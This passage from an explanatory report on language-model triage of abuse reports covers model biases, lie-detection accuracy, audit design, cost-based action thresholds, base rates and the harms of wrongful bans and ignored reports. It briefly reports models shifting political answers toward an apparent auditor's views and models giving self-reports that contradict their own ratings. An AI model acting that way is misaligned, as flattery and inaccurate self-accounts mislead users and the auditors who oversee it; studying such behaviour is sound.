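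These odds ratios make the effect sound bigger than it usually is. Swapping one person's gender changed 5% to 19% of verdicts, but the net shift in favour of women was 1.7 to 5.2 points because some changes went against them. Part of the effect came from couples, where a swap turns a same-sex relationship into a different-sex one. But when Sharma and colleagues left out romantic conflicts, the other person's gender still affected verdicts in all four models. Their posts were written by the person whose conduct was in question, while abuse reports usually come from the other side, so the size of the effect may differ in triage.

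A platform can't find this bias by asking the model about it. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), six models rated harassing a woman and harassing a man differently. The gap was 31% to 87% of the range of their average ratings across seven acts, which included torture and sacrificing a life. Asked directly which harassment was worse, four of the six mostly answered that they were equal.

### Sympathy and prestige

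People tend to see someone as more moral after learning that the person has been wronged, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for this effect with a story about Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. In one version the classmate returns it, and in the other the classmate breaks it. Lucia behaves identically in both, but the models rated her character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken. In an earlier study of people, the difference was 0.5.

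This effect makes the reasoning circular in triage. A report describes its writer, or the writer's friend, as a victim, which is the claim being assessed. If that description alone makes the writer seem more honest, the accusation is being counted as evidence that it is true.

Liu also measured halo effects, in which prestige in one respect affects a judgment about something else. These were mostly weaker in the models than in people. The models ordered a prestigious company to pay employees about 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary company for the same discrimination, compared with 3 times in research on human juries. They gave a doctor who embezzled from patients between three months less and thirteen months more in prison than a receptionist who did the same, while people gave the doctor about eight months more. An expert witness from Yale instead of Ohio State changed the rated likelihood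 of a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10, compared with 1.5 in people. A triage system should still keep follower counts and verification badges away from the step that assesses the evidence, since nobody has measured how they affect that assessment.

Liu's averages come from about ten usable answers per prompt, and some answers varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anywhere from $20 million to $325 million in the case against the prestigious company. Liu also excluded refusals. In a story in which a man assaults a woman he met at a party, three of the five models never gave a usable rating, although the test allowed up to 30 attempts. A triage system that did the same could fail to rate its most serious reports, and an average of its ratings would not show the failure.

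### Detail, vagueness and fragmented memories

How people tell a story also affects whether models believe it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to spot lies in courtroom testimony, descriptions of friends and hotel reviews, and examined the reasons they gave. The models treated specific detail as a sign of truth, and vagueness, hesitation and filler words such as "um" as signs of lying. They also tended to take strong emotion as sincere.

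Vagueness was a poor sign of lying in descriptions of friends. Llama 3.1 called 16 of these statements lies, citing vagueness, but 11 were true. One truthful speaker had mentioned "that whole reason" for avoiding someone without explaining it. Detail was a better guide in court, where Llama was right in 86% of the 29 cases in which it cited detail. It was a weaker guide for hotel reviews, where 7 of the 19 reviews that Llama accepted for being specific were fake, since it is easy to invent a balcony or a rude receptionist.

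These models are old, and a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its verdict. But a triage model with the same biases would favour fluent writers and careful liars over people who are upset, tired or writing in a second language. It would also favour anyone who uses a chatbot to add plausible detail.

Current evidence gives no reason to think models are good at spotting lies in text. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements, about half of them true. Each model used each of seven psychological theories of lying, sometimes with passages from the literature to consult. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgments, about the same as people. If that accuracy applies equally to true and false statements, a verdict of "truthful" has a likelihood ratio of 0.546/0.454, or 1.2. It would raise the probability that a report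 is true from, for example, 10% to 12%.

The theory changed how often the models believed statements far more than it changed their accuracy. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%, while truth bias, the share of statements a judge calls true whether or not they are, ranged from 32% to 88%. The lowest truth bias came from the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check. The highest came from Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people believe each other unless something prompts doubt. A platform that instructs its model to look for checkable details may therefore make it more suspicious without making it much more accurate. Reports about unrecorded calls offer few such details, so the extra suspicion there would fall mainly on people who could not have provided more.

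Memory research gives another reason not to penalise patchy accounts. In 2002 the psychologist Jane Herlihy and colleagues published a study of 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia whom they had interviewed twice. The refugees already had permission to stay in Britain, so they had little reason to invent anything. Their accounts of the same events still changed between interviews, more often in peripheral details than in central ones. Among those with severe post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews. In 2004 Charles Morgan and colleagues reported on more than 500 soldiers who had gone through mock captivity in survival training. The soldiers were worse at recognising their interrogator from a high-stress session than the one from a milder session.

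Researchers disagree about whether trauma also breaks up the memory itself. The psychologist Chris Brewin argues that it does in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, while David Rubin and colleagues, in 2016, found little difference in coherence between their accounts of traumatic events and other people's. Handling Dan's report doesn't require settling this. If he can't remember Leo's exact words, or gives the time as nine o'clock once and ten o'clock later, that is weak evidence about whether Leo threatened him, and it doesn't show that Dan is traumatised and therefore truthful. The evidence record can include "does not remember" as an ordinary answer, so that the rating model doesn't have to interpret a gap.

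### Bias in judging the messages themselves

Even when the platform can read a reported message, a model can judge the same words differently depending on whom they target. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested this with 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four models scored above 95% overall, but three missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed almost none.

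The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but called the sentence hateful when it named any other group. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it gave this kind of reason but recognised a group attack in other versions of the template. Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap remained. The definition did not mention immigrants, and one model became worse at detecting hate against them.

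Models can be harsher when judging a story in which a man mistreats a woman, and more lenient when judging a single sentence that insults women. A platform that measured only one of these tasks would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Moderation systems can also flag harmless messages because they contain a suspicious word. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services overreacted to terms such as "gay" while missing much of the hate aimed at disabled, Asian and Latinx people. Twitch's chat filter, AutoMod, caught only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting, according to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). It caught 6.8% in two collections of implicit hate, which expresses contempt without slurs. Newer models may handle identity terms better. Wang and Song found that most differences in false flags between groups disappeared when the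 test sentences were the same for every group, and that the rest came from slurs that members of a group use about themselves.

Language makes a much bigger difference. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems on sentences in eleven languages. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, a 2025 safety model, missed 9% of implicit hate in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard missed 1%, 16% and 40%, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless sentences that resembled hateful ones in every language. Both models normally screen requests to chatbots, so the test was outside their usual task. Two of the three researchers work at Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems.

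For triage, the most worrying result in that study may be that a small version of Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of counter-speech, meaning messages that quote or mention hate to oppose it. Abuse reports can also contain hateful language, as when they repeat a slur to show what happened, so a platform that runs its ordinary filter over incoming reports could treat the reporters as abusers.

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the problem persists in an older, widely used open toxicity model, which scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in Standard American English.

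The 2026 evidence on language models is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes six models that all preferred Standard American English when continuing a text, even one written in African American English. This does not show that they penalise the dialect in moderation, but an intake assistant with that preference could rewrite a reporter's words, or a quotation from the reported person, and change the meaning.

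### Politics and the choice of model

A platform can also change a model's political leaning by accident. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) describes models that looked for hate speech against political groups while using left-wing or right-wing personas. In two of the larger models, right-wing personas flagged more hate speech against right-wingers than left-wing personas did (50% versus 44% in one model, and 76% versus 63% in the other). In a small Llama model, left-wing personas flagged more hate speech against both sides. A prompt that gives a triage model a character, such as a campaigner for online safety, could have similar effects.

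Models also adapt their answers to who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on three sets of political questions. When the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, their answers moved right, by eight times as much as they moved in the other direction. The models that leaned furthest left moved most. An audit of political bias can therefore reflect who the auditor appears to be. The same tendency might lead a triage model to favour a reporter whose politics are obvious from the text.

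Two models can disagree about the same case even when the genders of the people involved don't change. Prama and colleagues' models read the same 475 posts, and in the version where a woman accuses a woman, OpenAI's model found partner violence in 15% and Llama 4 in 40%. That difference is far bigger than any of the gender gaps in mixed couples, so a platform's choice of model could matter more to a victim than their gender does.

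Disagreement between models often reflects different readings of the rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares models that applied Bluesky's moderation policy. The models usually chose the same label, and they relied on similar rules when they agreed and different ones when they disagreed. For example, Gemma 4 treated one post as an attack on Christians and labelled it intolerance, while Qwen 3.5 focused on its crude language and labelled it rude.

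Human moderators disagree too, so an audit should not treat their decisions as infallible. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million entries in Reddit moderation logs and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared an AI triage system with professional moderators on ten real comments from AOL's news site. They disagreed on four, including both examples of hate speech. The site's users agreed with the AI on 65% of decisions and with the professionals on 55%, but ten comments are too few to give reliable rates.

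### Auditing a triage system

An audit can begin with paired reports that differ in one attribute. For Maya's report, a tester could make four versions in which Leo and Dan are each a man or a woman, as Sharma and colleagues did, because a single swap would not show whether the gender of the accused or of the target caused a change. Other pairs could vary the reporter's dialect, language, stated politics or level of detail. Native speakers should write the dialect and language versions, since machine translation would test how the model handles translations. The set should also include an irrelevant description, such as being left-handed, because Arnold and colleagues found that these also made models decline more often. Each version needs several runs to distinguish real differences from random variation.

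The prompts should look like ordinary reports and give no hint of an audit. The tester should also try several words for each group, because "negro" and "afrodescendiente" produced such different results in Spanish.

For every run, the tester should record what happened to the report, including refusals, blocked prompts, answers the software could not read, "unsure" answers, and closed cases, because each affects the person who filed it. "Unsure" is often the right answer to an unverifiable claim, but it should be about equally common on both sides of a pair. A higher rate on one side means longer waits for those reporters if a person reviews every "unsure" case, or more lost cases if the system closes them.

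Comparing error rates requires reports that the platform later found to be true or false. The table shows an invented example with 400 such reports, 200 from each of two groups of reporters.

| | Reporters in group A | Reporters in group B |
|---|---|---|
| True reports acted on | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False reports acted on | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| All reports acted on | 50% | 50% |

The system misses 40% of group B's true reports and 20% of group A's. It also punishes twice as many innocent people on reports from group B as on reports from group A. Comparing action rates would not reveal either disparity, because the system acts on half of each group's reports.

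Testers have to group the same decisions in two ways because the two kinds of error harm different people. Missed true reports (false negatives) mainly harm the target, so testers should compare their rates by the group of the reporter or target. Wrongful penalties (false positives) harm the reported person, so testers should compare their rates by that person's group. A system that treats a dialect as aggressive might miss true reports equally often for every group of reporters and still wrongly penalise the dialect's speakers more often than other people.

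Reporting only one kind of error can make the worst-served group look well treated. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, the small Qwen3Guard model flagged 23% of harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin letters, the lowest rate among the eleven languages. But it also missed 72% of the implicit hate in that language, the highest rate.

Small samples can show gaps between groups that are due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system has a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups, and the audit has 100 cases per group, the measured rates for the best and worst groups will still differ by about 9 points on average. An audit needs about 200 cases per group to detect one group with an error rate 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect one 5 points higher. These sample sizes apply separately to true reports and false ones. Auditors can check a gap by shuffling the outcomes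 randomly among the groups many times and counting how often a gap that large appears.

The platform should also say which kinds of report its error rates do not cover, such as those about unrecorded calls.

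## Setting the threshold for action by the cost of each error

The invented inputs used so far give a 24% chance that Leo threatened Dan. Whether a moderator should act on that depends on how bad a false positive would be, such as banning Leo when he threatened nobody, and how bad a false negative would be, such as ignoring a real threat. The severity of these two errors determines the action threshold, the probability above which a platform should take a given measure.

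### Deriving the threshold

Call the probability that the report is true *p*, the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN. If the platform acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

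*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The cost of an error is how much worse its outcome is than that of the right decision in the same situation. The cost of wrongly banning Leo is how much worse things turn out than if the platform had left him alone. In 1968, the law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of a false accusation and the harm of a missed abuser, because doubling both leaves it unchanged. A more serious accusation therefore does not by itself require more or less proof. For example, both errors do more harm when the alleged abuse is stalking than when it is spamming.

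If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard of American civil courts. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Benjamin Franklin preferred a ratio of a hundred to one, which gives 99%.

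However, a 91% threshold doesn't guarantee Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people going free for each innocent person convicted. Suppose a court with this threshold hears 100 cases, and each defendant is 95% likely to be guilty. It convicts everyone, including about five innocent people, and no guilty person goes free. If each defendant were 85% likely to be guilty, the court would acquit everyone, and about 85 guilty people would go free. The mix of errors depends on the strength of the cases as well as on the threshold.

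### One report, two measures

If wrongly banning someone permanently is ten times as bad as failing to ban someone who deserves it, a permanent ban requires at least a 91% probability that the person deserves it. Maya's report falls far below that threshold.

A mute between Leo and Dan, which only stops them contacting each other, is a much smaller step than a ban. If Leo is innocent, he loses contact with one person for a while. If he did threaten Dan, he can do it again without a mute. If failing to separate them is four times as bad as separating them needlessly, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, so the same report justifies a mute but not a ban.

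The table shows how the answer changes with the assumed costs and with better evidence. The 98.8% figure comes from the earlier example in which three people on the call each write in.

| Measure | Assumed costs | Threshold | Maya's report (24%) | Dan's own report (50%) | Three direct witnesses (98.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mute | Missed threat 4 times as bad as a needless mute | 20% | Act | Act | Act |
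| Mute | 3 times as bad | 25% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| Mute | 2 times as bad | 33% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| Ban | Wrong ban 3 times as bad as a missed one | 75% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| Ban | 10 times as bad | 91% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| Ban | 100 times as bad | 99.0% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

The case for the mute is fragile. It fails if a missed threat is less than about 3.2 times as bad as a needless mute, or if Maya doesn't relay stories reliably. If she passes them on faithfully only 60% of the time, the probability drops from 24% to 13%, and a missed threat would have to be almost seven times as bad to justify the mute. The case against the ban is much stronger. At 24%, a ban makes sense only to someone who thinks that missing a guilty person is over three times as bad as banning an innocent one.

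Choosing the wrong option matters little when the expected costs are close. If a needless mute costs 1 unit and a missed threat costs 4, muting on Maya's report has an expected cost of 0.76 and doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.96, so a moderator who does nothing adds only 0.2 units of expected cost.

Asking Dan is still better than spending more time on the ratio, because his answer would move the probability to 50% or to about 1%, and either would settle whether to mute. If he answers quickly and honestly, deciding after his answer has an expected cost of about 0.26, a third of the cost of muting without asking. The platform can mute first and lift the mute later. His answer wouldn't change the decision about the ban, because 50% is still far below the 91% threshold.

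Once the mute stops Leo from reaching Dan, the remaining reason to ban Leo is the danger he poses to other people, so a missed ban should be judged only by the harm to them. That harm may be small if the user quarrelled with one friend, but it can be enormous if the user meets a new stranger every day.

### What base rates do to a good detector

The threshold applies to the probability that a report is true, not to the accuracy of the system that flags it. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reports, of which 1,000 are true, and its system flags 90% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones. It flags 900 true reports and 900 false ones, so half of its flags are wrong. The same system's flags would be wrong much less often if most reports were true, and much more often if very few were.

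| Share of reports that are true | True reports flagged | False reports flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 50% |
| 30% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 700 of 7,000 | 79% |
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 90% |

At a base rate of 10% and the costs assumed above, banning everyone the system flags would be much worse than doing nothing. The 900 wrongful bans cost 10 units each and the 100 missed cases cost 1 each, for a total of 9,100, while doing nothing would cost 1,000. Muting on the same flags would cost 1,300, with 900 for needless mutes and 400 for missed threats, compared with 4,000 for doing nothing. Even if a vendor truthfully advertises this system as 90% accurate, a platform needs to know the base rate to decide what to do with its flags.

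A ban requires a 91% probability that the report is true. If 10% of reports are true, reaching that probability takes a likelihood ratio of 90, and this system's ratio is 9. To reach 90 while still catching 90% of true reports, it could wrongly flag only 1% of false ones. That may be possible for messages on the platform's own servers. It looks hopeless for an unrecorded call without witnesses, since Markowitz and Levine's models judged the truth of written statements with a ratio of about 1.2.

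When the harm is rare, even a useful warning sign is wrong most of the time. Uber built a tool that scores the risk of pairing a particular driver and passenger. *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025) reports that in a 2018 test in Los Angeles, the tool correctly predicted 15% of sexual assaults on basic rides. A 2024 internal document included the complaint that the system still dispatched trips it had marked as high-risk. Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied that the tool can reduce incidents overall but can't reliably predict whether a single trip will end in one, and that refusing every late request from a bar would leave people stranded. Both points can be right. A weak signal justifies choosing a different driver, because a mistaken switch does little harm, but it is a poor reason to bar the original driver.

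### Why published figures don't reveal the base rate

The share of reports that lead to action is an obvious candidate for a base rate. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) cites figures from Twitter, which dealt with reports against 12.4 million accounts in the first half of 2020 and acted against 1.9 million. That is about 15%, if users had reported all the accounts it acted against. The figure predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company, now X, so it is mainly useful as an illustration.

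The share of reports a platform acts on depends on its threshold and its errors as well as on how many reports are true. A system that catches 90% of true reports and wrongly flags 10% of false ones acts on 15% of reports when about 6% are true. A stricter system that catches half of true reports and wrongly flags 2% of false ones also acts on 15% when 27% are true. An action rate of 15% therefore doesn't show that 15% of reports were true. Honest reports of things that happened but broke no rule also count as failures in this rate.

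A 2010 study by David Lisak and colleagues classed 5.9% of the 136 sexual assaults reported to one American university over ten years as false. A 2016 meta-analysis by Claire Ferguson and John Malouff put the rate of confirmed false reports to police at about 5%. Researchers in this field generally count a report as false only if an investigation found evidence that the crime did not happen. In Lisak's study, nearly 45% of cases went no further, for reasons such as insufficient evidence or a complainant who stopped cooperating. The 5.9% is therefore a minimum for the share of false reports, and the remaining reports were not all shown to be true.

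The measured rate of false reports also depends on how "false" is defined. In a 2005 British study, Liz Kelly, Jo Lovett and Linda Regan found that police had labelled 8% of rape reports false, but that only about 3% qualified under a strict reading of the official rules. Police reports differ from in-app reports in ways that probably affect the rate. Lying to the police is a crime and reporting to them takes hours, while an app may ask for only two taps and offer a refund.

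Steel found in court records that 400,181 Uber trips in the United States led to reports of sexual assault or misconduct between 2017 and 2022, although the company had disclosed only 12,522 accounts of serious assault for those years. Nilles said that about 75% of the reports were "less serious", such as flirting or comments on someone's looks, and that the company had not audited them, so some could be fraudulent attempts to get a refund. Uber employees also acknowledged that passengers probably underreport misconduct because of fear or shame. Both fraudulent reports and underreporting by real victims lower the share of reports that are true.

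The share of reports that are true, or the base rate, depends partly on a platform's policies. If a complaint brings a refund, some people will make false complaints to get one. Separating refunds from safety reports should raise the base rate, making each remaining report more credible. A platform can estimate its base rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of reports, though many sampled cases involving unrecorded events would stay unresolved.

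### What a wrongful ban costs

The ten-to-one ratio for bans was an assumption, and recent bans on Facebook and Instagram give some idea of the harm that should inform it. Constantin, citing *The New York Times*, describes Camille Hanson, the user whose appeal ended in an automated refusal. She ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, and her husband compared the ban to someone shutting their shop overnight.

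Some of the accusations attached to bans are worse than the bans themselves. Athenia Rodney had run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years when Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts. In Australia, Meta disabled the Instagram account of Madison Archer, a beautician, in June 2025 after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on ABC News, reports that the account had taken nine years to build and that Meta restored it and apologized only after ABC contacted the company. Archer was sure that no person had looked at the video.

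A false label of that kind can have consequences beyond the platform. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Meta's apps sent over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A platform can reduce the harm of a mistake by restricting an account without accusing the user, for example by telling the user that it has locked the account while it checks a video.

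More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The petition shows that many users are unhappy, but not how many bans were wrong. Meta has published two error rates that look contradictory. The company found that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content users produced in a quarter. But in January 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two in every ten removals the previous month might have been mistakes.

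The two figures are compatible because the first divides errors by everything posted and the second divides them by removals. With hundreds of billions of posts each quarter, an error rate of 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals. Someone facing a penalty needs the second kind of figure. Meta reported in May 2025 that it had roughly halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, but a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives late that year. None of these figures covers wrongful account bans, the most harmful error.

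The cases are limited evidence about triage by language models. Meta told the *Times* that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised, and nothing in the descriptions of Rodney's and Archer's bans suggests that a user's report triggered them. The cases are better evidence of the harm a wrongful ban does, which doesn't depend on what triggered it.

Wrongful bans may also affect some groups more than others. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that Meta's bans often affect queer and progressive accounts and that critics accuse the company of censorship. If one group bears most of the mistakes, the average harm per mistake doesn't capture all of the harm.

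### What an ignored report costs

The harms of doing too little are at least as well documented. The New York Times' *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road* (2025) describes a system with several thresholds. Uber suspends a driver while it investigates a serious allegation, such as forced kissing. Complaints of flirting or leering lead to an automated warning, usually without an investigation by an employee. Reports add "notations" to a driver's record, depending on their severity and the evidence, and Uber bars a driver after three notations. Its service for teenagers accepts only drivers with no reports of sexual misconduct.

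Taken on its own terms, this resembles the formula. A suspension during an investigation is cheaper than a permanent bar, so it needs less proof, and a missed case costs more when the passenger is a child. The *Times* investigation suggests that Uber set some of the thresholds badly. In 2017 the company's own data scientists found that incidents were 12 times likelier if a driver had previous reports of sexual misconduct. (Drivers who make more trips collect more reports and have more chances to offend, which may explain part of the gap.)

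In February 2023, three passengers complained about the same Pennsylvania driver within 15 days. One said he had asked whether she lived alone, and another said he had stopped the car to ask for her phone number. Uber sent him a warning and educational material. Less than two weeks after the last complaint, he picked up a 16-year-old girl, who alleges in a lawsuit that he groped and forcibly kissed her. Nilles said at least one of the earlier complaints came from a customer Uber had flagged for repeated fraudulent claims.

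The case of Timothy Alexander Greene in Oklahoma began with a second-hand report, like Maya's. In June 2020 a woman who had been drinking woke up in a car in an unfamiliar garage. Greene, her Uber driver, had taken her to his house. Her cousin, who had ordered the ride, reported it. Uber suspended Greene and spoke to the woman, who by Uber's account did not feel threatened, and then let him drive again with a warning. In May 2021 another intoxicated passenger woke up in his garage. A jury convicted him of sexual battery, and he was sentenced to ten years.

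Under the relay formula, Uber was right to give the woman's own account more weight than her cousin's. But she may have remembered little, and the trip's destination was logged, so no testimony was needed to establish it. This is a reason not to let a denial from Dan settle Maya's report if a log or message suggests otherwise.

These stories come mostly from lawsuits, which people file when an ignored report precedes an assault, but not when a driver is warned and never offends again. The cases therefore show how much harm a false negative can do, but not how often one happens. The Meta cases have the same limitation for wrongful bans.

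On paper, Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, has one of the lowest possible thresholds, because its policy is to ban every account it finds for a user whom someone reports for assault. But The Markup's *Dating App Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Stephen Matthews, a Denver cardiologist whom a woman reported for rape in September 2020, was still on Hinge in January 2023. The app had even promoted his profile. At least 15 women eventually said that he had raped or drugged them, and he is serving a sentence of 158 years to life.

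The journalists also created Tinder accounts and falsely reported them for sexual assault. Tinder soon banned the accounts. The same people could then open new accounts with the same names, birthdays and photos, or move to another Match Group app, so the ban did little to stop a determined offender.

A ban that offenders can evade needs a higher threshold. If it prevents only a share *s* of the harm, the benefit of a correct ban is *s* × C_FN, and the threshold becomes C_FP ÷ (C_FP + *s* × C_FN). When the two errors are equally harmful, a ban that prevents half the harm needs a 67% probability of abuse instead of 50%. Honest users who accept a wrongful ban suffer its full effect, while offenders re-register. Better checks on re-registration would therefore protect victims without requiring a lower standard of evidence.

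### Who sets the costs

The numbers 10 and 4 are arbitrary, and people who agree on every fact about Leo could choose others, since neither a threat nor a lost account has a market price. Any threshold involves the same kind of arbitrary choice, because a threshold *t* implies that a false positive is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) times as bad as a false negative. A platform that bans at 80% is treating a wrongful ban as four times as bad as a missed one, even if nobody there has thought about it. Writing the ratio down lets people outside the company dispute it.

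The costs of the two errors fall on different people, and the company that chooses the threshold bears neither directly. Steel quotes a 2021 brainstorming document in which Uber staff wrote that their goal was to "protect the company and set the tolerable risk level". The company's costs can differ a lot from its users'. Uber decided against mandatory cameras largely because, according to internal communications, they conflicted with treating drivers as contractors. Cameras would have supplied evidence for both accusers and wrongly accused drivers.

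Lawsuits shift some of the cost back to the company. In February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to a passenger who said that her driver had raped her. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026) explains that the jury held Uber responsible because the driver appeared to act on its behalf, but rejected the claim that its safety standards were negligent. Match Group faces lawsuits both for allegedly accommodating rapists and for banning users. The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of “Accommodating Rapists”* (2025) reports that six women whom Matthews attacked sued the company in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Hinge Faces Proposed $1.7 Billion Suit Over Alleged Unexplained Male-User Bans* reports that in November 2026 a man whom Hinge had banned filed a proposed class action for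 $1.7 billion over unexplained bans.

The same penalty also harms some people more than others. A ban is a nuisance to someone who can open a new account in five minutes, but it closed Hanson's business. A platform could set a higher threshold for users with more to lose, but that would give popular users more protection from complaints than everyone else. It seems fairer to use one ratio for each measure and to make the measure less destructive, for example by letting banned users download their photos and contacts.

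### Probability in speech governance

In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that platforms make too many decisions to enforce their rules perfectly, so they should accept error openly and decide what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Her example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical masks in March 2020. Facebook's automated systems blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while profiteers' advertisements got through. Any version of the rule would have led to both kinds of error, in different proportions.

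Douek contrasts this with an older view, borrowed from American free speech law, that treats each post as a question of individual right with a correct answer. She argues that because most of these choices have no right answer, platforms owe the public an honest account of their error rates and reasons. *Probably Speech, Maybe Free*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also treats probability as one of the logics platforms use to regulate speech, but examines how well such logics fit ideals of free speech.

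Douek later extended the argument from single decisions to whole systems, and Kate Klonick, another scholar of content moderation, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). As its title suggests, the reply objects to Douek's picture of earlier scholarship as preoccupied with individual high-profile cases. The exchange matters for triage because a platform can study its error rates and still owe an answer to a person whose case it got wrong. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board raised "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans.

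Douek's argument also applies only partly to abuse reports. She writes mainly about posts, where the typical mistake is misreading something everyone can see and the usual penalty is the loss of the post. In Leo's case, the mistake would be believing that he did something he didn't do. He would lose his account and might carry the accusation with him.

### Fairness as a right

Some critics reject weighing one kind of error against the other. They hold that an innocent person has a right not to be punished, which no amount of benefit to others can override. Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 against putting a number on reasonable doubt, partly because a society that does so openly accepts a known risk of convicting each innocent defendant. Others take an equally absolute position on behalf of accusers. Dingell (2026), a member of Congress from Michigan, wrote to Uber that it should accept no tradeoff,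 given the devastating impact of sexual assault.

When reports are uncertain, no policy can prevent every wrongful ban and also catch every case, because the first would require never banning anyone on testimony and the second would require banning everyone who is accused. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a middle position in 1981. He argued that a wrongful punishment does a moral harm on top of the suffering it causes. People have no right to the most accurate procedure possible, but they do have a right to procedures that give this moral harm its proper weight, and the same weight for everyone. In the formula, that means a high C_FP for anything that amounts to punishment, and the same C_FP for unpopular users as for everyone else.

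A right can also limit what counts as a reason to act. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. Any one of them is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, so if a bare preponderance of the evidence were enough, the organiser could win a case against every spectator, including the 499 who paid. Most people find this unjust, because none of the evidence is about the particular person.

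Cohen's puzzle can arise in triage. If 30% of the threat reports from one game lobby are true, every report from that lobby exceeds the 20% threshold for a mute before anyone reads it. A reasonable safeguard is to require, for every measure, some specific evidence about the reported person's conduct in addition to the probability. Maya's report meets this requirement because it names Leo, the call and the witness.

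The rights objection has much less force against a mute. At 24%, 76 of every 100 people in Leo's position did nothing wrong, so punishing all 100 would be outrageous. But a mute that temporarily blocks contact between two accounts need not be a punishment if it carries no finding of guilt, leaves no mark on Leo's record and expires unless better evidence arrives.

Small measures can add up to a large one. If forty people who dislike Leo each file a report and each report leads to a mute, he loses access to most of the platform even if no report meets the 91% threshold for a ban. The platform should count the total effect on one person and require the evidence for a ban once the mutes together amount to one.

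## How much evidence laws and platforms require

A platform can't rely only on the thresholds it has worked out, because laws and its own published policies also govern how it treats evidence. Very few of these rules state a percentage. They differ in what a reporter must supply, how sure the decision-maker must be, and what happens to people who report in bad faith.

The table compares four laws and the policies of two platforms. The laws are the EU's Digital Services Act, the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, the US Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images, and a Seattle ordinance on workers who find jobs through apps. The platforms are Twitch, a streaming service, and Patreon, a site where fans pay creators.

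| Rule | What the reporter must supply | How sure the decision-maker must be | Bad-faith reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
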